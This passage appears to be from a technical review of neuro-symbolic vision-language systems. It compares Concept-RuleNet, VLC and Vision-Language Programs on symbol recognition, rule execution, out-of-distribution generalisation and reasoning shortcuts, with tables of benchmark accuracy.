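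An average "yes" probability is also a poor substitute for such a count. InstructBLIP might give a high score to a symbol that isn't there, especially if it tends to answer yes. It might also give a low score to a real feature it can't recognise, which is a serious possibility because it scored below chance on blood cells and skin. Even a correct high score doesn't make a symbol useful. "Presence of nucleus", from a label-only rule for lymphocytes, is also true of other white blood cells, so it does little to identify a lymphocyte.

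A second measurement used OpenAI's o1 model to estimate how well the symbols would predict the class. The average estimate was 0.54 for Concept-RuleNet and 0.49 for label-only rules. This difference is small, and it is based on a language model's estimates for rules from three randomly chosen classes, not on tests with images.

Sinha and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument based on entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Hao and Floresca used for answers about damaged scans. They argue that grounding the symbols in an image lowers the sum of the symbols' entropies. But low entropy shows only that the verifier is confident. A symbol's entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.20 when its "yes" probability rises from 0.5 to 0.95, whether or not the symbol is really there. Learning about an image also can't increase entropy on average, whichever symbols a system uses, so the argument is no reason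 to prefer image-based rules over label-only ones.

Human labels would test the claim more directly. Wu and colleagues had volunteers mark which symbols were present in each of 120 images, and people could do the same for a few hundred blood cells and satellite photographs. Comparing these labels with the verifier's answers would measure concept accuracy and distinguish symbols that never appear in the images from symbols that the verifier reports by mistake.

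## Exact logic over recognised objects: the VLC experiments

Computer-generated test images make concept accuracy easy to measure, because the program that draws an image can also record every object in it. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (Chen, Vergari and Zhao, 2026) uses such images to test VLC (Vision-Language Circuit), a system in which a VLM names the objects in a picture and a logic circuit computes the answer from those names. The researchers give the circuit the correct rule for each task, so VLC avoids Concept-RuleNet's problem of vague or useless rules.

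### From "640, 280" to 920

Suppose an image shows two handwritten numbers, 640 and 280, and the task is to add them. VLC first prompts the VLM to read the numbers, without mentioning addition, and the VLM outputs "640, 280". A logic circuit works only with true and false values, so the system converts each number into ten binary digits, or bits:

640 → 1010000000

280 → 0100011000

The circuit adds these column by column from the right, much as people add on paper. If a and b are the two bits in a column and c is the carry from the previous column, then

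sum bit = a XOR b XOR c

next carry = (a AND b) OR ((a XOR b) AND c)

XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. No column in this example has two ones, so there is nothing to carry. The result is 1110011000, which is 920 in decimal.

If the rule is right and the VLM reads the symbols correctly, the circuit always gives the correct answer. But if the VLM misreads 280 as 230, the circuit will apply the rule exactly to the wrong number and give the wrong answer, 870.

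The circuit format doesn't seem to matter. When Chen and colleagues replaced the circuit for one task with a short Python program, accuracy barely changed.

### Three tasks, and more objects than in training

The images come from rsbench, a set of image generators and tests that Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. In the addition task, each image shows two handwritten three-digit numbers. In the XOR task, each image shows a row of three handwritten digits, each a zero or a one, and the answer is "true" if the number of ones is odd. In the shape task, each image shows three objects, each a square, triangle or circle in red, blue or yellow. The answer is "true" if all objects with the same shape have the same colour.

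Each task had 10,000 training images and 3,000 test images of this size. Further test images had five or seven objects, or five- or seven-digit numbers in the addition task. This is a covariate shift, since the images change but the rule doesn't.

Chen and colleagues compared VLC with four other methods, all using the same VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In the simplest method, the VLM answered directly after seeing five examples. In another, the researchers fine-tuned the VLM on the three-object images and their answers.

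In the third method, *Prism* (Qiao, Duan and colleagues, 2024), a VLM describes the image and a separate language model answers the question from the description. This split doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. On a general benchmark, GPT-4o scored 61% when it did both jobs and 61.6% when it answered directly.

The fourth is *ViperGPT*, by Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023), in which a language model writes a Python program that calls vision models. When asked how many muffins each child in a picture can have if they share fairly, ViperGPT wrote a program that counted the muffins (eight) and the children (two) and divided. On a test of multi-step questions about photographs, ViperGPT scored 48.1%, while BLIP-2, one of the vision models it calls, scored 44.7% on its own.

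The table shows task accuracy in percent. The three numbers in each cell are for three, five and seven objects (or digits per number).

| Method | Addition | XOR | Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 27.0 / 7.0 / 1.9 | 71.7 / 49.5 / 50.1 | 65.1 / 62.1 / 66.6 |
| Fine-tuned on answers | 79.7 / 2.5 / 1.4 | 99.8 / 46.6 / 52.0 | 100.0 / 64.3 / 57.8 |
| Prism | 50.2 / 46.2 / 30.7 | 51.1 / 50.2 / 50.5 | 58.3 / 55.1 / 56.4 |
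| ViperGPT | 19.7 / 1.9 / 0.0 | 85.7 / 45.4 / 42.7 | 96.6 / 91.2 / 84.7 |
| VLC | 54.6 / 57.8 / 52.1 | 97.4 / 72.8 / 60.3 | 96.0 / 90.0 / 92.2 |
| VLC, VLM trained to name objects | 86.5 / 68.3 / 53.1 | 99.8 / 90.5 / 83.8 | 100.0 / 99.2 / 97.4 |

Fine-tuning on answers worked very well for images like those in training and badly for larger ones. On XOR, accuracy fell from 99.83% with three digits to 46.55% with five, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Three binary digits can form only eight sequences, so a model can get them all right by memorising eight answers, which doesn't help it with five digits.

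Without extra training of its VLM, VLC did worse than fine-tuning on all three tasks at the training size. The gap was widest in addition, where VLC scored 54.62% and fine-tuning 79.65%. VLC did far better than fine-tuning on all larger images. ViperGPT narrowly beat this version of VLC on the shapes task with three objects and with five (91.18% to 89.97%), but not with seven.

The comparison favours VLC in one respect. A ten-bit circuit can only handle numbers up to 1,023, and five-digit numbers need 17 bits. The researchers have to supply a larger circuit for longer numbers, while the fine-tuned VLM has to extend the rule without help. Longer sums are also harder for a language model even when they are typed as text, so unfamiliar images do not account for all of the drop in accuracy.

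### Why the other two-stage methods failed

Prism and VLC gave the same VLM the same reading prompts, and its concept accuracy was very similar in both. Any large difference between the two methods' scores must therefore come from the second stage. On three-digit XOR, the VLM read every digit correctly in 97% of images, but Prism's language model got only 51% of the answers right.

That language model was small, with 7 billion parameters, and was prompted to output only the answer. XOR is much easier for a model that can write down a running count. The result shows that correct symbols aren't enough when a weak model has to answer immediately, but it is little evidence about leading models in late 2026, which can reason at length or write a program. Size alone didn't fix the problem, since a language model with 29 billion more parameters improved Prism's accuracy on five-digit XOR by only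 2%.

Shahid and Rothe came to a similar conclusion in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, using a system that learns its own multi-step inference procedure. Even when the system recognised symbols well, it did not reliably reason well about new combinations of them. VLC avoids this problem only because its reasoning isn't learned.

ViperGPT failed for the opposite reason. GPT-4o wrote one program per task, and all three were correct. But the addition program first called an object detector to find each digit, and the detector couldn't separate the digits properly. The same detector found the coloured shapes easily, which explains ViperGPT's high scores there. When CodeLlama-13B, a weaker model, wrote the programs instead, two of the three contained logical errors and accuracy on addition fell to almost zero.

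Exact logic added little running time. VLC took 452 seconds on the three-object shape test, compared with 432 for direct answering and 3,605 for ViperGPT, which may call several models for each image.

### Training the VLM to name objects

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned VLC's VLM to name the objects in the three-object images, without training it on the answers. This raised VLC's accuracy on three-digit addition from 54.62% to 86.46%, above the 79.65% from fine-tuning on answers. Much of the improvement carried over to larger images, with accuracy on seven-digit XOR rising from 60% to 84%.

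Seven-digit addition was an exception, gaining only one point. Training on short numbers evidently didn't teach the model to read long ones.

Both kinds of training used the same images, but training on the objects provided more information. An addition image has six digits to label but only one sum. A fairer comparison would train a VLM, which has no circuit, to write out the digits and then the answer. This would show how much of VLC's advantage remained when both models had the same labels.

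Larger VLMs also recognise the objects better. Increasing the model size from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters raised concept accuracy on the five-object images by 13% for addition, 19% for XOR and 58% for shapes. When the VLMs answered directly, accuracy on five-digit XOR stayed at about 50% whatever their size.

VLC also had an advantage with a second VLM, InternVL3.5-8B, but it was sometimes much smaller. This model read numbers well but could barely add them. It got 0.9% of three-digit sums right when answering directly and 85.9% as part of VLC. On seven-digit sums, VLC scored 78.7%, compared with 13.5% for fine-tuning on answers. But on seven-object shape images, fine-tuning scored 97.7% and VLC 98.0%. So a VLM can sometimes learn a rule, or something close to it, from answers alone.

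How much exact logic could help depends on whether a model is failing at reading the image or at reasoning, which varies by task. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) tested models on learning a visual concept from a few example images, then estimated how much each model's score would rise if either its reading or its reasoning were perfect. For InternVL3.5-8B, perfect reading would raise the score from 0.54 to 0.82, and perfect reasoning would raise it only to 0.65. For Qwen3-VL-8B, perfect reading would raise it from 0.57 to 0.61, and perfect reasoning to 0.79. InternVL3.5-8B, which gained most from exact logic in VLC's addition task, would therefore gain more from better reading in this one.

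### Right answers from misread images

VLC's task accuracy was often well above its concept accuracy, so many answers were right although the VLM had misread at least one object in the image. If correct symbols always give a correct answer, the size of this group is easy to calculate:

share of misread images answered correctly = (task accuracy − concept accuracy) ÷ (100% − concept accuracy)

The assumption is safe here. Given the true labels, the circuits got every answer right. With randomly corrupted labels, task accuracy fell but never went below concept accuracy.

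The table shows the results for VLC before any training of its VLM.

| Task | Objects | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Misread images answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 7 per number | 52.06% | 52.06% | 0% |
| XOR | 3 | 97.10% | 97.37% | 9% |
| XOR | 5 | 64.50% | 72.78% | 23% |
| XOR | 7 | 48.76% | 60.31% | 23% |
| Shapes | 3 | 91.49% | 95.97% | 53% |
| Shapes | 5 | 72.97% | 89.97% | 63% |
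| Shapes | 7 | 62.43% | 92.21% | 79% |

When the task is addition, a misread digit almost always makes the sum wrong. The sum is still correct only if the errors cancel exactly, as when a model reads 640 and 280 as 641 and 279.

Errors cancel more easily with XOR. Suppose the digits are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The number of ones is odd, so the answer is "true". If the VLM misreads the first digit as 0, two ones remain and the answer becomes "false". If it also misreads the second digit as 1, there are three ones again and the answer returns to "true", even though the model has now made two false statements about the image.

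Chance cancellation accounts for the XOR results quite well. If a model misreads each of n digits independently with probability p, the chance of an even number of misreadings, including none, is

(1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ) ÷ 2

With n = 7 and p = 9.75%, the model gives a 49% chance of reading all seven digits in an image correctly, which matches the VLM's rate. The formula predicts a task accuracy of 61%, and VLC scored 60.3%. About 12 of those 61 percentage points come from images in which errors cancel out.

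Recognition errors change the answer less often under the shape rule because an image can break it in several places. Suppose an image contains a red square, a blue square, a red circle and a yellow circle. If the VLM misreads the blue square as red, the circles still break the rule, so the answer is still "false". An image with more objects can break the rule in more places. This would explain why VLC's task accuracy on shapes rose from 90% to 92% between five and seven objects even though its concept accuracy fell from 73% to 62%.

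Some of the misreadings in the shape task may be harmless. The labels are ordered lists, so if the scoring compares them item by item, a VLM that names all the right objects in a different order gets no credit. In that case, the VLM would make fewer false statements than these figures suggest.

If we take the reported figures at face value, though, almost a third of VLC's correct answers on the seven-object shape images came with an incorrect list of objects. This matters because the list is the explanation that a user would see. Training the VLM to name objects reduced the problem, but VLC still listed the objects correctly in only 85.8% of these images, while answering 97.4% correctly. Errors that happen not to change the answer are different from reasoning shortcuts, which a system can learn when it trains on answers alone.

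The circuit therefore does not reduce hallucination in the reading step. It prevents reasoning errors, but it sometimes produces a correct answer from a misread image, which hides the misreading. In these experiments, only better recognition, from either training or a larger model, made the VLM's statements about the images more accurate.

### Unfamiliar colours, shapes and streets

Adding more of the same digits is a narrow kind of shift. Chen and colleagues also changed how the three-object test images looked. They coloured the digits red or rotated them by 10 degrees, and gave the shapes unseen colours or replaced them with unseen shapes.

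Red digits made little difference to VLC or to the VLM fine-tuned on answers. Rotation hardly affected XOR, but in addition it cost VLC 15 percentage points and the fine-tuned VLM 16. The contrast between the methods was clearest in the shape task:

| Method | Original | New colours | New shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on answers | 100.0% | 79.8% | 72.9% |
| ViperGPT | 96.6% | 50.2% | 50.2% |
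| VLC | 96.0% | 91.5% | 77.1% |
| VLC, VLM trained to name objects | 100.0% | 98.1% | 80.6% |

With new colours, VLC kept most of its accuracy. With new shapes, even the best version lost 19 points, and its lead over fine-tuning on answers was 8 points, compared with 40 on seven-object images. Exact logic helps more when a shift makes the reasoning longer than when it makes the objects harder to name.

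A general-purpose VLM may still read altered images more accurately than a small network trained for one task. In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) compared the two as the first stage of systems like VLC. Adding 3% random noise to images of handwritten arithmetic lowered accuracy by 21 points with specially trained networks and by 6 points with general-purpose models.

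The most realistic test of VLC used computer-generated street scenes, each with labels for 21 kinds of object or condition, such as red lights and stop signs. Traffic rules determine which of four actions are safe: going forward, stopping, turning left or turning right. For example, a red light means the car must stop, and a car that must stop can't go forward. An answer counted as correct only if it was right about all four actions.

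Before training, the VLM didn't get all 21 labels right in any image. After training on 6,820 labelled images, it got all 21 right in 37% of the ordinary test images and 32% of the out-of-distribution (OOD) images, which had different combinations of safe actions. VLC then had the highest task accuracy of any method on both sets. Prism scored 16% and 17%.

If the errors are independent, a concept accuracy of 37% corresponds to reading each of the 21 labels correctly about 95% of the time.

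### Where the rules come from

VLC needs a correct rule in symbolic form, but people usually state rules in ordinary language. Chen and colleagues tested whether a 7-billion-parameter language model could translate their task descriptions into logic. They compared each usable formula with the correct one on every possible input.

The formulas gave the right output on 80% of inputs for XOR, 45% for the shape rule, 51% for the traffic rules and 0.5% for addition. Random true-or-false outputs would match a yes/no rule about half the time, so the model had essentially failed on shapes.

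The test used a small model writing in an awkward format, so it probably makes the problem look harder than it is. GPT-4o wrote correct Python programs for the same three tasks as part of ViperGPT, and Python worked as well as a circuit where the researchers compared them. A stronger model could probably write the program for clear, self-contained rules like these.

A rule that is correct in one setting can be wrong in another, but none of VLC's tests changed the rule. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) cites encouraging results on unfamiliar data in structured settings, such as adding longer numbers than those in training. It calls for research on how much these benefits depend on the encoded knowledge staying valid in the new setting.

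### A comparison from 2022

Researchers compared the two approaches on real photographs before today's VLMs existed. In *Generalization Differences between End-to-End and Neuro-Symbolic Vision-Language Reasoning Systems*, Zhu, Thomason and Jia (2022) tested several neural networks that answered questions about images directly. They also built systems in which one model listed the objects in an image and their relations, another translated the question into a program, and the program computed the answer from the list.

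On familiar questions, the direct systems were usually more accurate, but they lost much of that advantage when the researchers changed the questions slightly. In one test, which swapped one object in each question for another, the best direct system's accuracy fell from 89.1% to 73.3%, while the best symbolic system's went from 74.3% to 74.1%.

Small changes in logic had a larger effect. Replacing "at least" with "less than" in one set of yes/no questions flipped the correct answers, and the accuracy of VisualBERT, a direct system, fell from 87.6% to 21.1% because it usually kept its old answer. One of the symbolic systems fell from 75.1% to 52.3%, which is better than VisualBERT's result but close to chance.

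The symbolic systems had trouble with some changes in wording. Replacing "at least" with "no less than", which doesn't change the meaning, halved one system's accuracy on counting questions but left VisualBERT's unchanged. The part of the system that translated questions into programs had not learned the new phrase, but it improved quickly after training on as few as five examples.

The result was very different when the images and questions came from another dataset. Zhu and colleagues trained both kinds of system on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, and tested them on VQA, an older set with questions written by people. The table shows accuracy on open questions, which exclude yes/no and counting questions.

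| System | Trained and tested on GQA | Trained on GQA, tested on VQA |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT (direct) | 81.8% | 78.7% |
| Symbolic | 60.1% | 8.3% |

The logic rarely caused the errors. The researchers checked 40 examples by hand and found that more than three-quarters of the programs were correct. But in 80% of the open VQA questions, compared with 5% on GQA, the program looked for an object that wasn't in the list. Sometimes the first model had missed the object, and sometimes it had used a different word, such as "bed" when the program was looking for a "mattress".

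A current VLM can avoid some of these mismatches because a program can query it about a mattress without relying on a fixed list of names. VLC's tests don't show how well that works, since every prompt for the shape task listed the possible shapes and colours.

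## Programs induced from a few labelled images: Vision-Language Programs

Chen and colleagues gave VLC the correct rule for each task, and in Concept-RuleNet a language model wrote rules without checking them against the images' labels. Vision-Language Programs (VLP) has to find the rule itself, sometimes from only 12 labelled images. In *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2026) use a VLM to list what each image shows. They then search for a short program that fits the labels.

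Many of the tasks are Bongard problems, a kind of puzzle that Mikhail Bongard published in 1970. Each puzzle has six positive images that follow a hidden rule and six negative images that break it. The solver must work out the rule and, in this version, decide whether new images follow it.

### From twelve pictures to a program

Suppose the positive images all show a birthday cake with candles, and one of the negative images shows candles but no birthday cake. VLP first prompts the VLM to list notable objects, properties and actions in the images, up to ten of each. These lists might include "birthday cake", "candles", "colourful" and "blow". The VLM then takes the images one at a time and records which of the listed items it detects.

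A small programming language supplies the functions that work on these records. Some check whether an object, property or action is present, and others count. The language also has "and", "or" and "not". For ten seconds, a search combines functions and symbols into programs, runs each program on the labelled images and keeps the most accurate one. In this example, it finds:

```
(and (exists_object (get_objects IMG) candles)
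     (exists_object (get_objects IMG) birthday cake))
```

The program returns "true" if the VLM's record for an image contains both objects. When the VLM had to write a rule directly, its rule required only candles and so also fitted the negative image. This is a reasoning error rather than a hallucination, because the negative image did contain candles.

If several programs are equally accurate, the search prefers those whose symbols have high weights:

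weight = (positives with the symbol ÷ all positives) × (positives with the symbol ÷ all images with the symbol)

A symbol in all six positive images and one negative image has a weight of 6/6 × 6/7, or 0.86. If it appeared in three negative images, its weight would be 6/6 × 6/9, or 0.67. Using equal weights instead changed each VLM's average accuracy by only about one point at most.

Twelve labels are a weak test of a rule, because a search through thousands of programs may find some that fit by luck. A program that answered yes or no at random would match all 12 about once in 4,096 tries. Wüst and colleagues found that longer searches tended to overfit, producing programs that fit the examples but did worse on new images.

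### Large gains on rendered scenes, small ones on photographs

The main test used five open VLMs and five datasets:

- Bongard-HOI has 166 tasks about what people do with objects, such as carrying a surfboard.
- Bongard-OpenWorld has 200 tasks with freely worded concepts, such as a lighthouse by the sea.
- Bongard-RWR has 60 tasks that use photographs to show abstract concepts, such as roundness.
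- COCOLogic has ten tasks with logical rules about COCO photographs, such as "a dog or a car, but not both".
- CLEVR-Hans3 has three tasks about computer-rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders.

The last two provide 20 labelled images per task instead of 12. For comparison, each VLM also wrote a rule in words after seeing all the labelled images, then applied it to the new ones. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent, first for this direct method and then for VLP. Balanced accuracy gives positive and negative images equal weight, so guessing scores 50%.

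| VLM | HOI | OpenWorld | RWR | COCOLogic | CLEVR-Hans3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 60.5 / 77.7 | 59.2 / 67.5 | 47.2 / 53.9 | 71.5 / 81.0 | 48.3 / 74.4 |
| InternVL3-14B | 66.9 / 74.3 | 62.5 / 64.7 | 51.4 / 52.8 | 78.4 / 76.7 | 48.3 / 73.3 |
| Kimi-VL | 59.8 / 69.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 | 46.4 / 52.5 | 77.9 / 70.1 | 50.0 / 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.2 / 68.8 | 66.2 / 62.9 | 49.7 / 49.2 | 73.2 / 80.5 | 46.1 / 86.1 |
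| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.0 / 74.5 | 68.5 / 66.3 | 55.8 / 58.3 | 73.9 / 79.1 | 50.0 / 66.1 |
| Average change | +8.7 | +1.2 | +3.2 | +2.5 | +26.7 |

On CLEVR-Hans3, programs raised accuracy by 16 to 40 points. On the four sets of photographs, they raised it by 3.9 points on average but lowered it in five of the 20 comparisons. The overall average weights each dataset equally, so CLEVR-Hans3 accounts for 63% of the total gain with only three of the 439 tasks.

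VLP's advantage seems to come from the search. In another test, the VLMs received the same records of objects and actions that VLP uses, but had to write the rule themselves. Their average accuracy was 56% to 62%, no better than when they worked from the images, while VLP averaged 66% to 71%. As with Prism, written symbols did not help much when a small model still had to do the reasoning.

Unlike the direct method, VLP also starts with hints about the form of the answer, because Wüst and colleagues chose the programming language's functions to suit each dataset. For COCOLogic they included counting and "exclusive or", which its rules need, and for CLEVR-Hans3 they left out actions.

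Extra labelled images improved the programs but not the direct method. With 20 labelled images of people carrying surfboards, InternVL3-14B's program checked only whether someone was holding something. With 100, it checked whether someone was holding a surfboard or standing with one. This is more specific, but it would still accept someone who was standing beside a surfboard and not carrying it.

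### GPT-5 with and without programs

Wüst and colleagues tested whether a model that reasons at length before answering still needs a separate search. They used the two datasets with the most complex logic and ran each system once.

| System | COCOLogic accuracy | Tokens | CLEVR-Hans3 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, long reasoning | 81.8% | 108,346 | 46.7% | 106,922 |
| Qwen3-VL, programs | 78.8% | 22,341 | 68.3% | 5,052 |
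| GPT-5, high reasoning | 78.5% | 115,813 | 65.0% | 98,046 |
| GPT-5, no reasoning, programs | 81.8% | 17,404 | 68.3% | 8,058 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning, programs | 84.3% | 183,387 | 70.0% | 84,642 |

For GPT-5, the gain in accuracy is too small to rely on. CLEVR-Hans3 has 60 test images, so 65.0%, 68.3% and 70.0% mean 39, 41 and 42 correct answers. The reduction in computation is much clearer. GPT-5 with programs and no reasoning used about a seventh as many tokens as GPT-5 with high reasoning on COCOLogic, and a twelfth as many on CLEVR-Hans3. It also took 37% as long on COCOLogic and 8% as long on CLEVR-Hans3.

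These results may not hold for the best models of late 2026. According to *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026), GPT-6 Astra reaches human performance in two-dimensional spatial reasoning, so a program may have less room to improve its results.

### Do programs help more on unfamiliar images?

Wüst and colleagues suggest that the gains on CLEVR-Hans3 are large because its rendered scenes are probably further out of distribution for VLMs than photographs are, and structured reasoning may help more when a model is less certain of what it sees. If so, this would be good evidence for using a symbolic layer on out-of-distribution images.

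But CLEVR-Hans3 also has some of the most complex rules. One requires a small metal cube and a small metal sphere, so a system has to combine size, material and shape for two objects in scenes that usually contain five to ten. A VLM that is bad at combining facts would do badly on this rule even if the scenes were familiar.

COCOLogic partly separates the two explanations, because it has complex rules but ordinary photographs. Programs gained only 2.5 points on average there, which suggests that complex rules alone don't produce a large gain. However, the direct method already scored 72% to 78% on COCOLogic, against 46% to 50% on CLEVR-Hans3, so programs had less room to improve.

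It is also unclear how unfamiliar the rendered scenes were to the models. InternVL 2.5, the predecessor of two of the tested models, was trained partly on CLEVR-Math, a set of arithmetic questions about scenes in the same style (*Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models*, 2024).

Another result suggests that programs need good perception, and that they help most when a VLM can name the parts of a scene but can't combine them, rather than when its perception is uncertain. Wüst and colleagues checked how often the VLM's initial lists contained the objects, properties and actions that the true rule needed. VLP tended to do best on datasets where the lists were most complete, and worst on Bongard-RWR, where they were least complete.

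The experiment also did not test the method on new images that differ systematically from the examples. CLEVR-Hans3 was designed for such a test, with accidental cues that hold in its training and validation images but not in its official test images. Wüst and colleagues took their test images from the validation set, where the cues still hold.

A better test would use the same rules with both kinds of image, for example asking for two small metal objects in photographs and a single cube in rendered scenes. In the first version of the paper, Wüst and colleagues listed robustness to out-of-distribution data as a topic for future work.

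### Why accuracy fell on some photographs

The largest loss was Kimi-VL's 7.8 points on COCOLogic. About 13% of its object lists there were malformed, which probably contributed to the loss. The model often repeated items until it ran out of space. Software repaired the lists automatically, but the repaired lists were less informative and sometimes contained hallucinations.

Some of the smaller losses may be noise. In the main test, the VLMs chose each word at random, weighted by its computed probability. When they always chose the most probable word instead, InternVL3-14B went from losing 1.7 points on COCOLogic to gaining 10.6, and InternVL3-8B went from gaining 6.7 points on Bongard-RWR to losing 5.0. Kimi-VL still lost 5.6 points on COCOLogic.

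Wüst and colleagues blame the losses on Bongard-OpenWorld on labelling errors. In a task about wooden floors in living rooms, the positive images include a dining area and a staircase. In another about gift boxes with pink ribbons, both test images show white ribbons. A VLM may write a loose rule that tolerates a mislabelled example, whereas the search rewards a program for fitting every label, including the wrong ones. Their project page lists consistency under noisy labels as a strength, but here fitting the wrong labels causes the losses.

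This mechanism is plausible but leaves several things unexplained. Wüst and colleagues show four faulty tasks out of 200, but don't report how many there are in total or how the scores change without them. The labels were the same for every VLM, yet programs raised InternVL3-8B's accuracy by 8.3 points and lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's by 3.3. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023), who introduced the dataset in *Bongard-OpenWorld*, found that people score 91.0% on it. Most of the tasks must therefore be solvable, and labelling errors can't account for most of the gap between people and VLP, which scored 59% to 68%.

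Poor symbols are another possible cause. Wu, Ma and colleagues tried an early symbolic method of their own, in which GPT-4 extracted concepts from image captions and a procedure compared the concepts across images. It scored 55.5%, while GPT-4 scored 63.8% when it reasoned freely over captions from the same captioning model. They attributed the failure to irrelevant concepts from the VLM. Ideas such as "aerial view" are also hard to express as a list of objects, properties and actions.

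One way to limit such losses is to use a program only when it fits the examples well. In *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) tested a system on Bongard's original drawings that ran a program if it classified at least 90% of the examples correctly, and otherwise let the VLM reason in words. Given the true rule, Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified 83.5% of held-out drawings correctly in words, 82.1% with programs and 86.5% with the combination. Programs were more accurate than words on spatial rules (79% to 74%) but less accurate on rules about number (76% to 88%).

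When the combined system also had to find the rule, it solved 51 of 99 problems, compared with 44 for Claude alone and about 47 for the average person. A 90% threshold wouldn't catch every bad program, because a program can fit the examples for the wrong reason.

### Correcting a model by removing "red" and "gold"

For the CLEVR-Hans3 rule about a small metal cube and a small metal sphere, Qwen3-VL's symbols led to one such program. It checked whether an image either contained a red object or lacked a gold metal cylinder, but not both, and it fitted 19 of the 20 labelled images by accident.

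Because the program was readable, Wüst and colleagues could see that it relied on colour. They checked the images, confirmed that red and gold were probably accidental cues, and removed both words from the list of available properties. The search then had to find other programs, and accuracy rose by 13.3% without any retraining of the VLM. If this means percentage points, the gain is equivalent to eight of the 60 test images.

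A similar correction helped with size. InternVL3-8B had listed "small" and "large" as properties but often omitted them when describing individual images. Wüst and colleagues added functions that query the VLM directly about whether an image contains, for example, a cube that is small compared with the other objects. With these functions, InternVL3-14B's accuracy rose from 73% to 96%. The direct queries evidently recovered information that the general descriptions had omitted, although adding them also steered the search towards size.

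Both corrections depend on someone noticing what is wrong. That is fairly easy with coloured blocks, but a user who doesn't know the true rule may not be able to tell an accidental cue from a real one. Wüst and colleagues measured the improvements on the same three tasks that prompted the changes, so the gains may be smaller on new tasks.

### Records that are incomplete or wrong

Like VLC, VLP can give a wrong answer when the VLM misreads an image. It can also fail earlier, because no program can require candles if "candles" is missing from the initial list.

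The instructions may also cause the VLM to leave objects out of its records of single images. One example in the prompt shows a table and a cup, both on the list of objects, with an instruction to record neither because no listed property applies to them. A VLM that followed this example would leave out a birthday cake that had none of the listed properties.

VLP's gains in accuracy come from finding better rules. Wüst and colleagues measured whether the records were correctly formatted and whether the initial lists contained the right words. They did not report how often the VLM recorded something that wasn't in an image, so their results don't show whether VLP reduces visual hallucination.

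*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) gives a better idea of how much misreading images lowers performance. It tested VLP with newer models on a game in which the player sees rendered scenes of coloured blocks, wedges and pyramids, proposes new scenes and tries to discover a hidden rule. In a second version, the models received exact written descriptions instead of images. The table shows the share of games in which the models found the rule.

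| Model | Direct, images | Programs, images | Direct, descriptions | Programs, descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 35.7% | 17.9% | 43.6% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 33.6% | 35.7% | 58.6% | 54.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.9% | 10.7% | 33.6% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.6% | 11.4% | 2.1% | 49.3% |

When the models worked from images, programs halved GPT-5 mini's success rate and raised the other three models' rates by only two or three points. Exact descriptions raised VLP's success rate by 19 to 46 points, so misreading the images was a major obstacle. With these descriptions, programs greatly helped the two open models, but for GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the four, they did slightly worse than direct reasoning.

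VLP was better at predicting whether a scene followed the rule than at finding the rule. With images, its predictions were right 59% to 72% of the time, compared with 36% to 52% for the direct method. The CLEVR-Hans3 experiment measured only this kind of prediction, so VLP's high scores there don't show that it found the correct rules.

Even with exact descriptions, VLP failed in about half of the games. A system with the game's full rule language and a vision model trained on its scenes won 92% of games from images. VLP's general-purpose language lacks some of the concepts the game needs and can't easily express spatial relations. Wüst and colleagues showed that GPT-5 could add functions such as "above" and "below", which let VLP solve two Bongard problems about triangles and circles, the only two they tried this on.

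Exact rules can also help during training. In *RuleForge*, Xu, Wang and Zheng (2026) trained VLMs on 86,000 computer-drawn Bongard problems. The models learned to identify rules and to write programs that draw scenes following a given rule. Software ran the programs and rewarded the models when the scenes obeyed the rule. On new combinations of rules, one model's accuracy at choosing the right rule from several options rose from 37.6% to 66.0%. A model trained this way can choose a rule without a separate search, but its choice doesn't come from a program that a user could inspect and edit.

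## How a symbolic model can answer correctly from misread facts

VLC sometimes gave the right answer from a misread image because the errors happened to cancel out. A system can also learn to misread images in a consistent way that keeps its answers right. This can happen when developers train the symbol-reading component using feedback only on the final answers. Many do so because labelling every object in every training image is expensive.

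Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut as a case where a model fits the training answers as well as any model of its type could, but misreads the symbols. Training longer on the same answers can't remove the shortcut, because the model's score is already as high as it can get.

### Two readings, one answer

In these systems, a neural network estimates how likely each reading of the symbols is, and fixed rules turn each reading into an answer:

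p(answer | image) = the sum of p(reading | image) over all readings that give that answer

Training raises the probability of the correct answer. If two ways of reading the images both lead to the correct answer for every training image, this objective does not favour the true one.

The XOR task, which asks whether a row of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones, shows how misreading can stay hidden. A model trained on rows of four digits could read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still answer correctly, because swapping all four digits doesn't change whether the number of ones is odd.

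| Digits | Correct answer | Model's reading | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | true (three ones) | 0, 1, 0, 0 | true (one one) |
| 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | true (three ones) | 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 | false (two ones) |

If a row of n digits contains k ones, the model reads n − k ones. Its answer is always right when n is even, because k and n − k are then both odd or both even, and always wrong when n is odd. The model therefore has 100% task accuracy and 0% concept accuracy on four-digit rows, and checking its answers on more of them would not reveal the misreading. Adding a fifth digit, which is a covariate shift, lowers task accuracy to 0%.

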